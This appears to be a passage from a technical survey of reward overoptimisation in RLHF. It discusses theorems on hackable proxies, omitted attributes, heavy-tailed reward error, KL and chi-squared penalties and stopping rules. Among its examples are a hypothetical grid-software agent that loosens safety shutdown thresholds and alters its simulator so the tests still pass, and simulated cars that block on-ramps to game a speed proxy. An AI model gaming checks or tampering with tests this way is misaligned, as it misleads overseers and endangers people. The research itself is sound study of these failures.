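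*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) treats the gap between the two scores as a measure of overoptimisation. A gap alone is a poor reason to stop, because selection inflates the proxy reward even while the true reward is improving. In the medical example, the gap was already about 29 points when the gold score peaked. A fall in the second model's score is better evidence that optimisation has gone too far. Wolf and colleagues compare the whole distribution of scores, because averages can hide disagreement about the highest-scoring outputs, which affect optimisation most.

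Changes in length or style are easy to track, but someone has to know which changes to look for. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to favour apologies, which a developer tracking only length could miss. In the same paper, overoptimised answers produced visibly different patterns of activity inside the policy. Those patterns could help detect problems nobody had anticipated, but the paper's illustration compares only eight overoptimised answers with eight normal ones.

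Correcting one visible change can also cause another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) added a length penalty while training a 3-billion-parameter language model. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but the model became overconfident and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its multiple-choice accuracy did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy had stayed at their original levels. Anyone tracking only length would have judged the correction a success.

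Lamparth and colleagues proved that scores on a fixed set of test answers can't distinguish a successful correction of a reward model's bias from one that moves the bias elsewhere or lowers the true reward, even if the test uses the true reward. The difference appears only in the outputs of the optimised policy. They recommend running best-of-n or reinforcement learning from at least two reference policies, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness. They reviewed 30 published correction methods and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere or lowering the true reward.

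## Is any proxy safe to maximise without limit?

Experiments can test only a finite amount of optimisation. Theorists have also asked what happens in the limit, when a system finds the policy with the highest possible proxy reward.

A proxy is safe to maximise without limit if its reward is within some small ε of the true reward on every output the system could produce. The output with the highest proxy reward then has a true reward within 2ε of the best available, because the proxy reward can be at most ε too low for the best output and at most ε too high for the chosen one. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01, unlimited optimisation loses at most 0.02 of true reward.

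Developers usually can't establish this guarantee for a learned value function, because it must hold for every possible output and they can test only a sample. Several theorems describe what happens under weaker guarantees.

### Proxies that never reverse a preference

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a higher proxy reward can never mean a lower true reward. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that they rank in opposite ways:

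J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

where J is a policy's average total reward. If no such pair exists, the two reward functions are unhackable. The definition permits ties, so an unhackable proxy may ignore some differences that matter. A proxy that gives every policy the same score is also unhackable, but it is useless, and Skalse and colleagues call it trivial.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. One that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. Ignoring differences in the rooms' value can also be harmless. If the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2, a proxy that counts clean rooms never reverses the owner's preferences. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy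 does reverse one, because it scores the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5 together) above the kitchen alone.

All this assumes that the robot either always cleans a room or never does. Suppose instead that policy A cleans the attic 60% of the time and does nothing else, while policy B cleans the attic 50% of the time and always cleans the kitchen. The attic-and-bedroom proxy gives A 0.6 and B 0.5, but their true rewards are 0.6 and 1.5. Because the proxy now ranks the worse policy higher, it is no longer unhackable.

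Skalse and colleagues proved that randomised policies do this to every proxy that isn't trivial or equivalent to the true reward. The reason is that total reward is linear in the policy's occupancy measure, which records how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted:

J(π) = Σ occupancy(s, a) · R(s, a)

For a chatbot that gives one answer to a prompt, the occupancies are the probabilities of each answer, and the expected reward is the sum of each probability times that answer's reward. We can picture each policy as a point whose coordinates are its occupancies, and a reward function as a direction, along which reward rises fastest. Let p and t be the directions of the proxy and the true reward, each scaled to length 1, and let θ be the angle between them. Unless θ is zero, a step along p − t raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward, each in proportion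 to 1 − cos θ.

A policy that gives every action some probability leaves room for such a step. So if a set of policies contains even a small region with room to move in every direction, a non-trivial unhackable proxy must rank all the policies in the set exactly as the true reward does. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, but nothing about how the environment works. Restricting the set to policies with nearly the highest proxy reward doesn't avoid the problem, because the smaller set still contains such a region.

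When there are only finitely many policies, however, such as the eight ways of always or never cleaning each room, a useful unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward almost always exists. One can be found by starting with the true reward and gradually turning its direction towards one that would reverse some preference. Just before the first reversal, the reward function gives equal value to two policies that the true reward ranks differently, but it hasn't reversed any preference. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the original statement by adding the condition that the policies' occupancy measures must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for instance, a proxy that doesn't rank them correctly must either reverse them or be trivial.

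A real training run meets these conditions only in part, so the impossibility theorem doesn't strictly apply. A language model gives every possible answer some probability, but there are vastly more possible answers than weights in the network, so adjusting the weights can't move the policy in every direction. Computers also store weights with finite precision, which makes the set of policies finite. This helps little, because the recipe for an unhackable proxy starts from the true reward. With so many policies, the recipe would probably also produce a tie after a tiny turn, so the proxy would have to be almost perfect.

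A bigger limitation is that hackability is a poor guide to harm. A robot that fully maximises the attic-and-bedroom proxy always cleans two rooms, so it earns at least 2 of the 3 available points. Maximising this proxy is therefore safe, even though the proxy is hackable once the robot is allowed to randomise. Skalse and colleagues consider their own definition "arguably too strict", partly because a proxy can count as hackable merely for overlooking good policies. They give the example of a robot learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) likewise points out that we can't tell from hackability whether the resulting policy is beneficial, harmful or catastrophic.

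*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition, by Laidlaw and colleagues, that is closer to what a developer wants to know. It applies to proxies that correlate with the true reward under the reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable only if the policy that scores highest on it has a lower true reward than the reference policy. If the robot's reference policy cleans each room half the time, with a true reward of 1.5, the attic-and-bedroom proxy is not hackable.

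### Proxies that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a more specific flaw, a proxy that leaves out some of what people care about. In its model, people care about L attributes of the world, and their utility rises with each one. The proxy includes fewer than L attributes and rises with each one it includes. Every improvement uses limited resources, and each attribute has a lowest possible value. A robot keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

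If this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the robot could reduce an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resources to increase an included one, and raise the proxy further.

Whether that does serious harm depends on the shape of people's utility function. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem assumes that pushing the attributes far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or has utility below any chosen level. This tends to hold when each further improvement in an attribute adds less utility for the resources it uses. Optimising the proxy can then push true utility below any level, provided an attribute the proxy omits can fall far enough.

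Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives a two-attribute example that makes this concrete. Applied to a chatbot, let x be how enjoyable its answers are and y how accurate they are, with negative values for answers that mislead. True utility is x + y. The resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, so each extra point of an attribute uses twice as much as the one before. The proxy measures only enjoyment:

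| Enjoyment (proxy) | Accuracy | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| 2.00 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.25 | −0.04 | 4.21 |
| 4.32 | −5.23 | −0.91 |

At first, large gains in enjoyment reduce accuracy only slightly. Near the end, raising enjoyment by 0.07 lowers accuracy by more than five points. If accuracy could fall to −100, true utility would end at about −96.

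Neth points out that the lower limit can prevent the collapse. If accuracy can't fall below 0, optimisation stops when enjoyment reaches about 4.25, and true utility is then also about 4.25. That is lower than where it began if the chatbot started in the table's first row, but slightly higher if it started at x = 2 and y = 2, with resources to spare. The theorem's assumption also excludes any utility function with a lowest possible value, although optimisation can do harm with those functions too.

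Neth therefore proposes a different condition, Actual Balance. It holds when some attribute the proxy omits is above its minimum today, and every possible world with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. Optimising the proxy completely must then leave people worse off than they are today. With a minimum of 0, the chatbot in the first row satisfies this condition, but the one at x = 2 and y = 2 doesn't. The condition is plausible for accuracy or honesty, since few people would give up all of either for more enjoyable answers.

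The harm can be much smaller than "arbitrarily low" suggests. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a content recommender that affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Maximising the sum of only the first two gives about 7.1 for each of them and 0 for the others. The total of 14.1 is well below the possible 20. It is also below the starting total of 16 for a system that begins with 1 for each included attribute and 7 for each omitted one.

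RLHF meets some of the model's assumptions. Reward models omit things that raters can't see, such as what happens to a shopper after the conversation ends. Attributes sometimes compete for resources, as when a long answer leaves less of the reader's attention for the important part. But correcting a date needn't make an answer less enjoyable, and when attributes don't compete, optimisation doesn't require sacrificing one for the other. No training run completes the optimisation, and Neth stresses that the results don't show how soon the decline begins.

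### Can a designer repair an incomplete proxy?

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer is to make the system hold every omitted attribute at its current value, so that any gain in the proxy is a gain in true utility. A chatbot with enjoyment and accuracy both at 2 could then raise enjoyment to 4 without losing accuracy, which would raise true utility from 4 to 6. The remedy is difficult to apply because the system must protect attributes that its designers couldn't list.

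The other remedy is to let a person replace the proxy at regular intervals. This alone guarantees nothing, because the robot could ruin an omitted attribute for a negligible gain before the person reacts. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot doesn't waste resources and that it changes the world slowly compared with how often the person intervenes. The person should then reward whichever attributes currently add the most utility for the resources they use, and change the proxy when other attributes start to add more. In the chatbot example, the person would start in the first row, reward enjoyment until it reached 3.32 and then stop, because improving either attribute would no longer be worth the loss in the other.

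Combining the remedies gives the strongest result. If the robot trades only the most valuable attribute against the least valuable one at each step and keeps the rest constant, it converges to the best possible world.

Neth objects that a designer who could measure every attribute and its effect on true utility wouldn't need a proxy. A less demanding approach requires only that someone can tell whether things are getting better or worse, so that they can stop the system and build a new proxy. Even this is hard when harm appears late or has several possible causes. Wolf and colleagues tested repeated rounds of labelling, which is close to this approach. Fresh comparisons show whether people prefer the new outputs without anyone having to list what they value, but they don't help with anything the raters can't see.

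### Proxies that include everything but weigh it wrongly

A proxy can include everything that matters and still be too simple. In Neth's example, the true utility is αx + βy, but nobody knows the weights α and β, so the designer uses x + y. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem doesn't cover this case. The case matters for reward models because people who compare whole answers reveal something about every quality they notice, but the model may still learn the wrong balance between those qualities.

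In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) work out when such proxies fail. They consider an agent that values more of every attribute people care about, and nothing else, but may trade the attributes off differently from people. They assume that the attributes are bounded and that the agent's power to optimise keeps increasing.

Such an agent ends up on the Pareto frontier, the set of states where improving one attribute must make another worse. By the theorem, there is a proxy of this kind that brings true utility down to η or less, whatever optimisation method the agent uses, if and only if people value some point on that frontier at η or less. The proof shows that for any point on the frontier, one can construct a function that rises with every attribute and has its maximum at that point.

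In one example, an agent runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Its most preferred outcome can still be to serve as many meals as possible with no customer satisfaction. Including every attribute therefore rules out waste but not extreme trade-offs.

How much is lost depends on how wrong the trade-offs are. In the chatbot example, suppose the proxy is x + w·y, where the correct weight w is 1. Calculus gives the optimum at 2ˣ = 20/(1 + w) and 2ʸ = 20w/(1 + w). With no floor on accuracy, complete maximisation leads to:

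| Weight on accuracy | Enjoyment | Accuracy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 0.5 | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
| 0.1 | 4.18 | 0.86 | 5.05 |
| 0.01 | 4.31 | −2.34 | 1.97 |

A proxy that undervalues accuracy by half loses less than 3% of the achievable utility, even under unlimited optimisation, while one that undervalues it a hundredfold loses 70%. The loss is limited here because each attribute becomes steadily harder to increase. When attributes trade off at a constant rate, smaller errors can cause large losses. Cross and colleagues give the example of a true utility of 2a + b and a proxy of a + 2b. If a + b can't exceed 10, maximising the proxy gives a = 0 and b = 10, for a true utility of 10 instead of the possible 20.

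Some guarantees resemble a benchmark score in that they limit the share of states a proxy values wrongly. Suppose two trains at a railway junction can each go straight or turn, and people value the four combinations at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0 on a scale from 0 to 1, where the last is a crash. A proxy can agree with people on the first three and still value the crash at 1, so maximising it causes the crash. More generally, if people value no state at 1, a limit on the share of wrongly valued states rules out catastrophe only if it allows no errors.

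In a continuous world, the designer might require that the proxy rarely differ from the true values by more than some tolerance. Cross and colleagues prove that, however strict this requirement is, some catastrophic proxy meets it. They construct one by adding a spike in the proxy's value at the worst possible state, thin enough that the proxy still passes. This extends the previous section's one-in-a-million example to arbitrarily rare errors.

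They concede that this proxy isn't natural and that they have proved only that catastrophic proxies exist. To estimate how likely one is, they would need to know which proxies training tends to produce. Neural networks seem to favour simple functions, which might make thin spikes unlikely. But a preference for simplicity can give any particular function almost any probability, depending on the language used to measure simplicity.

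### How many bits would a safe objective need?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a designer would have to convey for a highly capable agent to be safe on average. They study objectives that depend only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about.

Catastrophe can be defined using two baselines. The higher one is the best average result from a policy that contains no information about the world or the designer's wishes. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. The lower baseline is the best average result from a highly capable agent that understands the world but maximises a goal chosen without any information about the designer's wishes. A superintelligent robot maximising a random function of its camera images might rearrange the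 world into something unrecognisable. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between these baselines, so a catastrophic agent does worse than the best uninformed policy.

Their main theorem makes several assumptions. The designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then learns everything relevant and chooses the policy with the highest proxy reward. Which outcomes the agent can bring about is unrelated to how good they are, and knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. To avoid catastrophe, the proxy must then contain at least this much information about the true reward:

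bits ≥ (1/p) · KL(threshold ‖ lower baseline)

Here p is the highest average probability with which a capable agent can bring about any particular outcome. The KL divergence, measured in bits, compares two coins whose chances of landing heads are the threshold and the lower baseline. (The exact formula adds half a standard deviation to the baseline.)

A simple case shows where the 1/p comes from. Suppose the possible outcomes fall at random into 1,000 groups, and only one group will turn out to be achievable. The designer doesn't know which, so the proxy must rank a good outcome first in nearly every group. Information about one group doesn't help with any other. If the threshold is 0.5 and the lower baseline is 0.001, each group needs about 4 bits, so the total is about 4,000 bits. If p is one in a billion, the total is about 4 billion bits. A choice between two answers conveys at most one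 bit, so Stiennon and colleagues' 64,832 comparisons would fall far short.

Marklund and colleagues expect realistic numbers to be much larger. They describe a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid, where an outcome is the entire future record of requests, data and logs. Specifying one good outcome might take terabytes, and the designer might need millions or billions of alternatives in case the first ones prove unachievable. If the proxy rewards few outages and good results in simulation tests, the agent could loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so the tests still pass. The designer could forbid this after thinking of it, but there are too many such failures to list in advance.

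The assumption that outcomes give no information about one another is doubtful. If it were true, reward models couldn't rank new answers better than chance, but they do. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version of their result, in which similar outcomes form groups with the same value. In this version, p is the probability of reaching any outcome in a group. They argue that p stays tiny, because when one outcome is out of reach, similar ones probably are too.

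That argument is weak for broad groups of futures, such as all those in which the power stays on and nobody has tampered with the safety thresholds. A capable agent could nearly always reach some future in that group, even if it couldn't reach a particular one. If p were 0.5, the formula would require only about 8 bits. More might be needed, since this is a minimum, but the theorem would no longer show that a safe objective is impractical. A reward model can also draw on information besides human comparisons, since one built from a language model starts with whatever its training text conveyed about what people want.

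Marklund and colleagues also prove that a suitable limit on the agent's capability can turn a poor proxy into a useful one, which they call Goldilocks' law. The agent starts from an even mix of the policies that do best without any information, and optimises the proxy under a KL penalty with β = 1/λ, so a larger λ means stronger optimisation pressure. If some of these policies can turn out better than others, then for any positive number of bits there is some proxy and some λ above 0 that together beat the higher baseline on average.

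This is because, when λ starts to increase from 0, the average true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the policies' proxy rewards and true rewards, so even a slight positive covariance brings an initial gain. At large λ, only the few highest-scoring policies matter, and their scores may be mostly error. The theorem doesn't guarantee a large gain or give a value of λ to use.

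Like this model, a single run of RLHF fixes the proxy beforehand, but the policy never learns everything about its environment. Developers also usually stop training before deployment, so the deployed system no longer explicitly maximises the proxy. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether such systems are safe. They also suggest that agents could keep learning what people want while working, which would remove the need to supply all the information at the start.

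### Do these results overstate the danger?

The theorems on omitted attributes and wrong trade-offs assume that optimisation runs to completion, which no real system achieves. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) explain why training always falls short of its stated objective. The network can't represent every policy, the training data are only a sample of the situations the system will meet, and the algorithm doesn't find the best available weights. This makes the worst cases harder to reach, but Maier and colleagues still count it as a further risk, because a policy that fails to maximise its objective may do something else that nobody intended. Incomplete optimisation probably helps against a thin spike, but it gives no protection against an agent that has learned the wrong goal from limited data.

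The proofs also concern the worst possible proxy, which may not be the one that training produces. Some errors are harmless even in the limit, such as the mildly wrong weights above or, under suitable conditions, light-tailed error. Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that, with some care, developers had usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice.

Optimisation selects for high-scoring errors even when they are rare. More capable systems also come closer to the theorems' assumptions, because they search more thoroughly and can affect more of the world, including attributes that the proxy omits. For example, an agent with access to a power grid's control software has many more ways to make the grid less safe than a chatbot that can only write text.

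Maier and colleagues conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimisation. They argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, because it depends on how the proxy's largest errors compare with the largest values of a goal that nobody can write down. They consider eventual harm a plausible default, since a complex goal leaves many ways for the error to grow. Their doubt about locating the breaking point is well founded for human values. Gao and colleagues extrapolated their best-of-n curve successfully, but they could compute the gold reward of every answer. The claim that eventual harm is a plausible default is more speculative, because it rests on an argument about what the errors are probably like rather than measurements of them.

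Restricting a system's outputs is an alternative to limiting optimisation, because the guarantee that makes unlimited optimisation safe has to cover only the outputs the system can produce. If a customer-service system can send only one of fifty approved replies, people can rate all fifty for a given message, and the system can safely pick the one with the highest rating, as long as the ratings are sound. A system that writes its own replies has too many possible outputs for anyone to check in this way.

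## Does keeping the policy close to its starting point prevent the failure?

The KL penalty and other limits on optimisation pressure keep the proxy unchanged and restrict how far the policy can move from the reference policy, whose answers people have had a chance to check. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked no better than stopping early, so the penalty's value depends on whether a small KL divergence rules out serious failure, which it does for only some kinds of error.

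### Light and heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and examines what happens to the true reward as the KL penalty weakens. The result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. The error has a light tail if the probability that it exceeds t shrinks at least exponentially as t grows, and a heavy tail if that probability shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

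With light-tailed error that is independent of the true reward, a weaker penalty brings ever more true reward. Because the proxy is a sum, the factor by which the optimal policy multiplies each output's reference probability splits in two:

exp(proxy/β) = exp(true reward/β) · exp(error/β)

If the true reward and the error are independent, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of true reward. The policy therefore earns as much true reward as if developers had trained it on the true reward with the same β. For a normally distributed true reward with a standard deviation of 1, the average rises by 1/β, which is 1 point at β = 1 and 10 points at β = 0.1. The only drawback is that some of the policy's KL divergence comes from raising the error instead of the true reward. This share is half if the error varies as much as the true reward.

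Kwa and colleagues state this result for all light-tailed errors, but it needs a slightly stronger condition. With an exponential tail, the average of exp(error/β) becomes infinite once β is small enough, and then no optimal policy exists. Tails that thin out faster, such as a normal distribution's, avoid this problem.

With heavy-tailed error, that average is infinite for every β. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t², so that about one output in a trillion has an error above a million. A new policy could give such outputs once in 100,000 answers and otherwise behave like the reference policy. With this tail, errors above t average 2t, so the average proxy reward rises by about 20. The KL divergence is about 0.00001 · log(10 million), or 0.00015 nats after a small correction. The table compares this with a more extreme policy and with an exponential tail:

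| Chance of an error above t | Errors made more common | New probability | Rise in average proxy reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t² | above 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 20 | 0.00015 |
| 1/t² | above 1 billion | 1 in 10 million | 200 | 0.0000024 |
| exp(−t) | above 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 10 |

When the proxy reward has a heavy tail, the policy can gain any amount of it while its KL divergence from the starting policy shrinks towards zero. Its average true reward barely changes, because nearly all its answers are the same as before. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although it means only that optimisation fails to improve the true reward. The average true reward would fall far only if the rare outputs with very high proxy reward were also extraordinarily harmful.

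The proof shows that such policies exist for every heavy-tailed error, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and that the true reward could still grow under an ordinary KL penalty. They are more pessimistic about a fixed cap on KL divergence. Once rare, extreme errors supply most of the proxy reward, making those errors larger raises it more than improving ordinary answers does. They also proved that selecting outputs by a threshold can fail when errors are heavy-tailed. If one keeps only outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a very high value, nearly all of them passed because of one huge error, and their average true reward is no better than before selection.

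### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues looked at the scores of two open reward models, since light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were roughly normal, and a 1.4-billion-parameter model's scores for random strings of tokens were too. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for random strings were light-tailed, but a chat model would hardly ever produce such text.

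Samples give little information about outputs rarer than one in 16,000, so the researchers also searched directly for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one they found was so improbable that using it in 1% of answers would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average score by less than 0.03. With the same KL divergence, a developer could pick the best of about 1.7 million answers. The researchers searched only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, but they found nothing like the gains at low KL divergence shown in the table. Other rewards may behave differently, such as a trading agent's profit, which Kwa and colleagues mention because financial returns are known to have heavy tails.

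Light tails are reassuring only if the error is also independent of the true reward, and Kwa and colleagues think that real reward models violate this condition. In their example, the true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error is zero for outputs with a true reward outside the range −1 to 1, and normal with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 for outputs inside it. The proxy is right on average at every level of true reward, and its errors have light tails. But almost all the highest scores go to outputs inside the range that happen to have large positive errors, so under extreme selection the average true reward approaches 1 instead of growing without limit.

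Dependence between error and true reward could also explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the outputs the proxies overrated most also had features that lowered their gold-model scores. If so, a KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

### Chi-squared divergence

KL divergence is so small for the policies in the table because it uses the logarithm of how much likelier an output has become. Outputs that become ten million times as likely contribute a factor of only 16. Chi-squared divergence uses the ratio itself:

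χ²(new ‖ reference) = Σ new(y) · ( new(y)/reference(y) − 1 )

The chi-squared divergence is 0.64 for the policy that answers "yes" 90% of the time instead of 50%, not far from the KL divergence of 0.37. For the two heavy-tailed policies it is 100 and 10,000, so it rises as the policy becomes more extreme, while the KL divergence falls.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turned this into a guarantee for proxies that correlate with the true reward under the reference policy. If r is that correlation, and gains over the reference policy are in standard deviations of each reward, then

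true gain ≥ (1/r) · ( proxy gain − √(1 − r²) · √χ² )

The proof starts by standardising both rewards and subtracting r times the true reward from the proxy. This leaves the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain, which has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 − r² under the reference policy. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can move the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The unexplained part can therefore contribute at most √(1 − r²) · √χ² to the proxy gain, and the rest must be r times the true gain.

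If r = 0.8, then √(1 − r²) is 0.6, and any proxy gain above 0.6 · √χ² guarantees an improvement. For long, varied answers, best-of-n has a chi-squared divergence of (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), or roughly n/2. With normally distributed proxy rewards, this gives:

| n | Proxy gain | χ² | Guaranteed true gain | True gain if the rewards are jointly normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.8 | 0.45 | 0.93 |
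| 10 | 1.54 | 4.3 | 0.37 | 1.23 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 9.3 | 0.05 | 1.49 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 49 | none | 2.01 |

The guarantee is strongest at about n = 5 and ends after n = 21. Extending it to best-of-1,000 would require a correlation of about 0.99. The true reward doesn't necessarily fall beyond these points, as the last column shows. The guarantee is cautious because it holds for every true reward with the given correlation, including the least favourable one.

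The formula can also be nearly exact. In Gans's three-output example, r is 0.88. At β = 0.02, chi-squared divergence is 1.1, and the formula guarantees that the average true reward rises by at least 0.086. It rises by 0.107. At β = 0.005, where the bad output has taken over, KL divergence is only about three times as large as at β = 0.02, but chi-squared divergence is 23. The formula then allows for a fall of up to 0.20, and the true reward falls by 0.19.

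A developer can estimate r by having people rate a sample of the reference policy's outputs. With 200 ratings and a true correlation of 0.8, the estimate would typically lie between 0.75 and 0.85, so the guarantee could end anywhere from about n = 15 to n = 32. Rare errors are a more serious problem. In the earlier example of a reward model that is wrong about one output in a million, r is 0.99998, but nearly any sample would give an estimate of exactly 1, and the formula would then wrongly place no limit on optimisation. Heavy tails can also make the formula unusable. For example, a distribution with a 1/t² tail has infinite variance, so the correlation doesn't exist.

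### Penalising where a policy ends up

For a chatbot that gives one answer to each prompt, comparing the probabilities of answers is enough to measure how far it has moved from the reference policy. A system that acts over many steps can stay close to the reference policy at every step and still end up in very different states. Laidlaw and colleagues studied a simulated insulin controller whose proxy put weight on the cost of insulin. Giving slightly less insulin each time barely changed the controller's choices but pushed the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

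They therefore penalise differences in occupancy measure, which records the situations a policy reaches as well as its actions. They proved that penalties on action probabilities, including KL and chi-squared divergence, can't give a comparable guarantee, because for each such penalty there is some environment where the penalised score goes up and the true reward goes down. Occupancy measures are hard to calculate directly, so the researchers train a second network to tell which of the two policies reached a given situation, and estimate the divergence from its output.

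The table below gives the median true reward over five runs. Higher is better, and the scales differ between tasks. "Chatbot" is RLHF with a larger reward model as the true reward, and in this task the two kinds of penalty coincide.

| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
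| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |

Without a penalty, every policy became much worse than its reference. In the traffic task, for example, the proxy was average speed, and the self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps so that motorway traffic could move freely. Both penalties prevented such collapses. The occupancy penalty also allowed real improvement in the glucose task, where the usual KL penalty allowed none. For the chatbot, the difference between the penalties was smaller than the variation between KL runs, so the result is weak evidence for replacing KL divergence in ordinary RLHF.

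These results use the best penalty strength, which the researchers could identify only because they could measure the true reward. The theory recommends a strength based on r, but its guarantee doesn't ensure that a policy can achieve any gain. Laidlaw and colleagues constructed cases where a policy could improve both rewards but the formula never guarantees an improvement. Instead of penalising distance, developers can also use the same definition of a correlated proxy to train against the worst true reward that fits the correlation.

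### Why the true reward turns at a boundary

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses occupancy measures to explain when the decline begins. In an environment with finitely many states and actions, the possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a shape with flat faces and corners. Each corner is the occupancy measure of a policy that never randomises. We can again picture each reward function as a direction. Optimising the proxy moves the policy's occupancy measure in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face. It must then move along the face, and this new direction can reduce the true reward.

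A chatbot with three possible answers to a prompt is simple enough to work out by hand. Its polytope is a triangle, with one corner for always giving A, one for always giving B and one for always giving C. Suppose the proxy rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0, the true rewards are 0.3, 1 and 0, and the policy starts by giving each answer a third of the time. The steepest way to raise the proxy reward at first is to replace C with both A and B:

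| Stage | A | B | C | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| Reaching the edge | 53% | 47% | 0% | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| Reaching the corner | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The proxy reward and the true reward rise together until the policy reaches the edge, because their directions are only 48 degrees apart. After that, the policy can gain proxy reward only by replacing B with A, which is slightly better under the proxy reward but much worse under the true reward.

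This picture leads to a stopping rule. Suppose the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction is at most θ. A step at an angle φ to the proxy's direction is then at most φ + θ from the true reward's direction, so it can't reduce the true reward as long as φ + θ is below 90 degrees. The step gains proxy reward at cos φ times the fastest possible rate, and cos φ equals sin θ when φ + θ is 90 degrees. The developer should therefore stop when the gain in proxy reward per unit of distance drops below sin θ times the fastest rate.

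With θ at 48 degrees, the threshold is 75% of the fastest rate. The policy gains proxy reward at the fastest rate until it reaches the edge, and at 9% of that rate afterwards, so the rule stops it at the edge, where the true reward is highest. If the gain per unit of distance never increases during training, the rule picks the point with the best worst-case true reward. Karwowski and colleagues expect most training methods to satisfy this condition approximately.

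They tested the idea in small simulated environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated worlds with up to 512 states. They built each series of proxies by gradually mixing the true reward with an unrelated one. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true reward ended below its peak, but this never happened with the stopping rule.

Because the rule is cautious, it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. In the chatbot example, it would also stop at the edge if A were actually worth 1 and B were worth 0.8, although continuing would raise the true reward from 0.91 to 1. Most of the simulated runs had no decline to prevent, so stopping early could only reduce their reward. The 19.3% figure depends on how the researchers generated their proxies and is weak evidence of how often language models will get worse.

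A developer has to know θ to use the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from expert judgements or from the quantity of training data. If the estimate is too small, the rule can stop optimisation too late and may offer no protection. If it is too large, the rule is safe but gives up more reward.

### Pessimism in best-of-n

In best-of-n, a single number controls both how many good answers the developer has to choose from and how many of the reward model's mistakes. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, calculated the cost of this. Let ε again be the reward model's average squared error, here on the reference policy's answers. Choose some good policy for comparison, and let C be the average, over that policy's own answers, of how many times likelier it makes them than the reference policy does. For rewards between 0 and 1, ignoring constants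 and logarithms, best-of-n falls short of the good policy by at most

C/n + √(nε)

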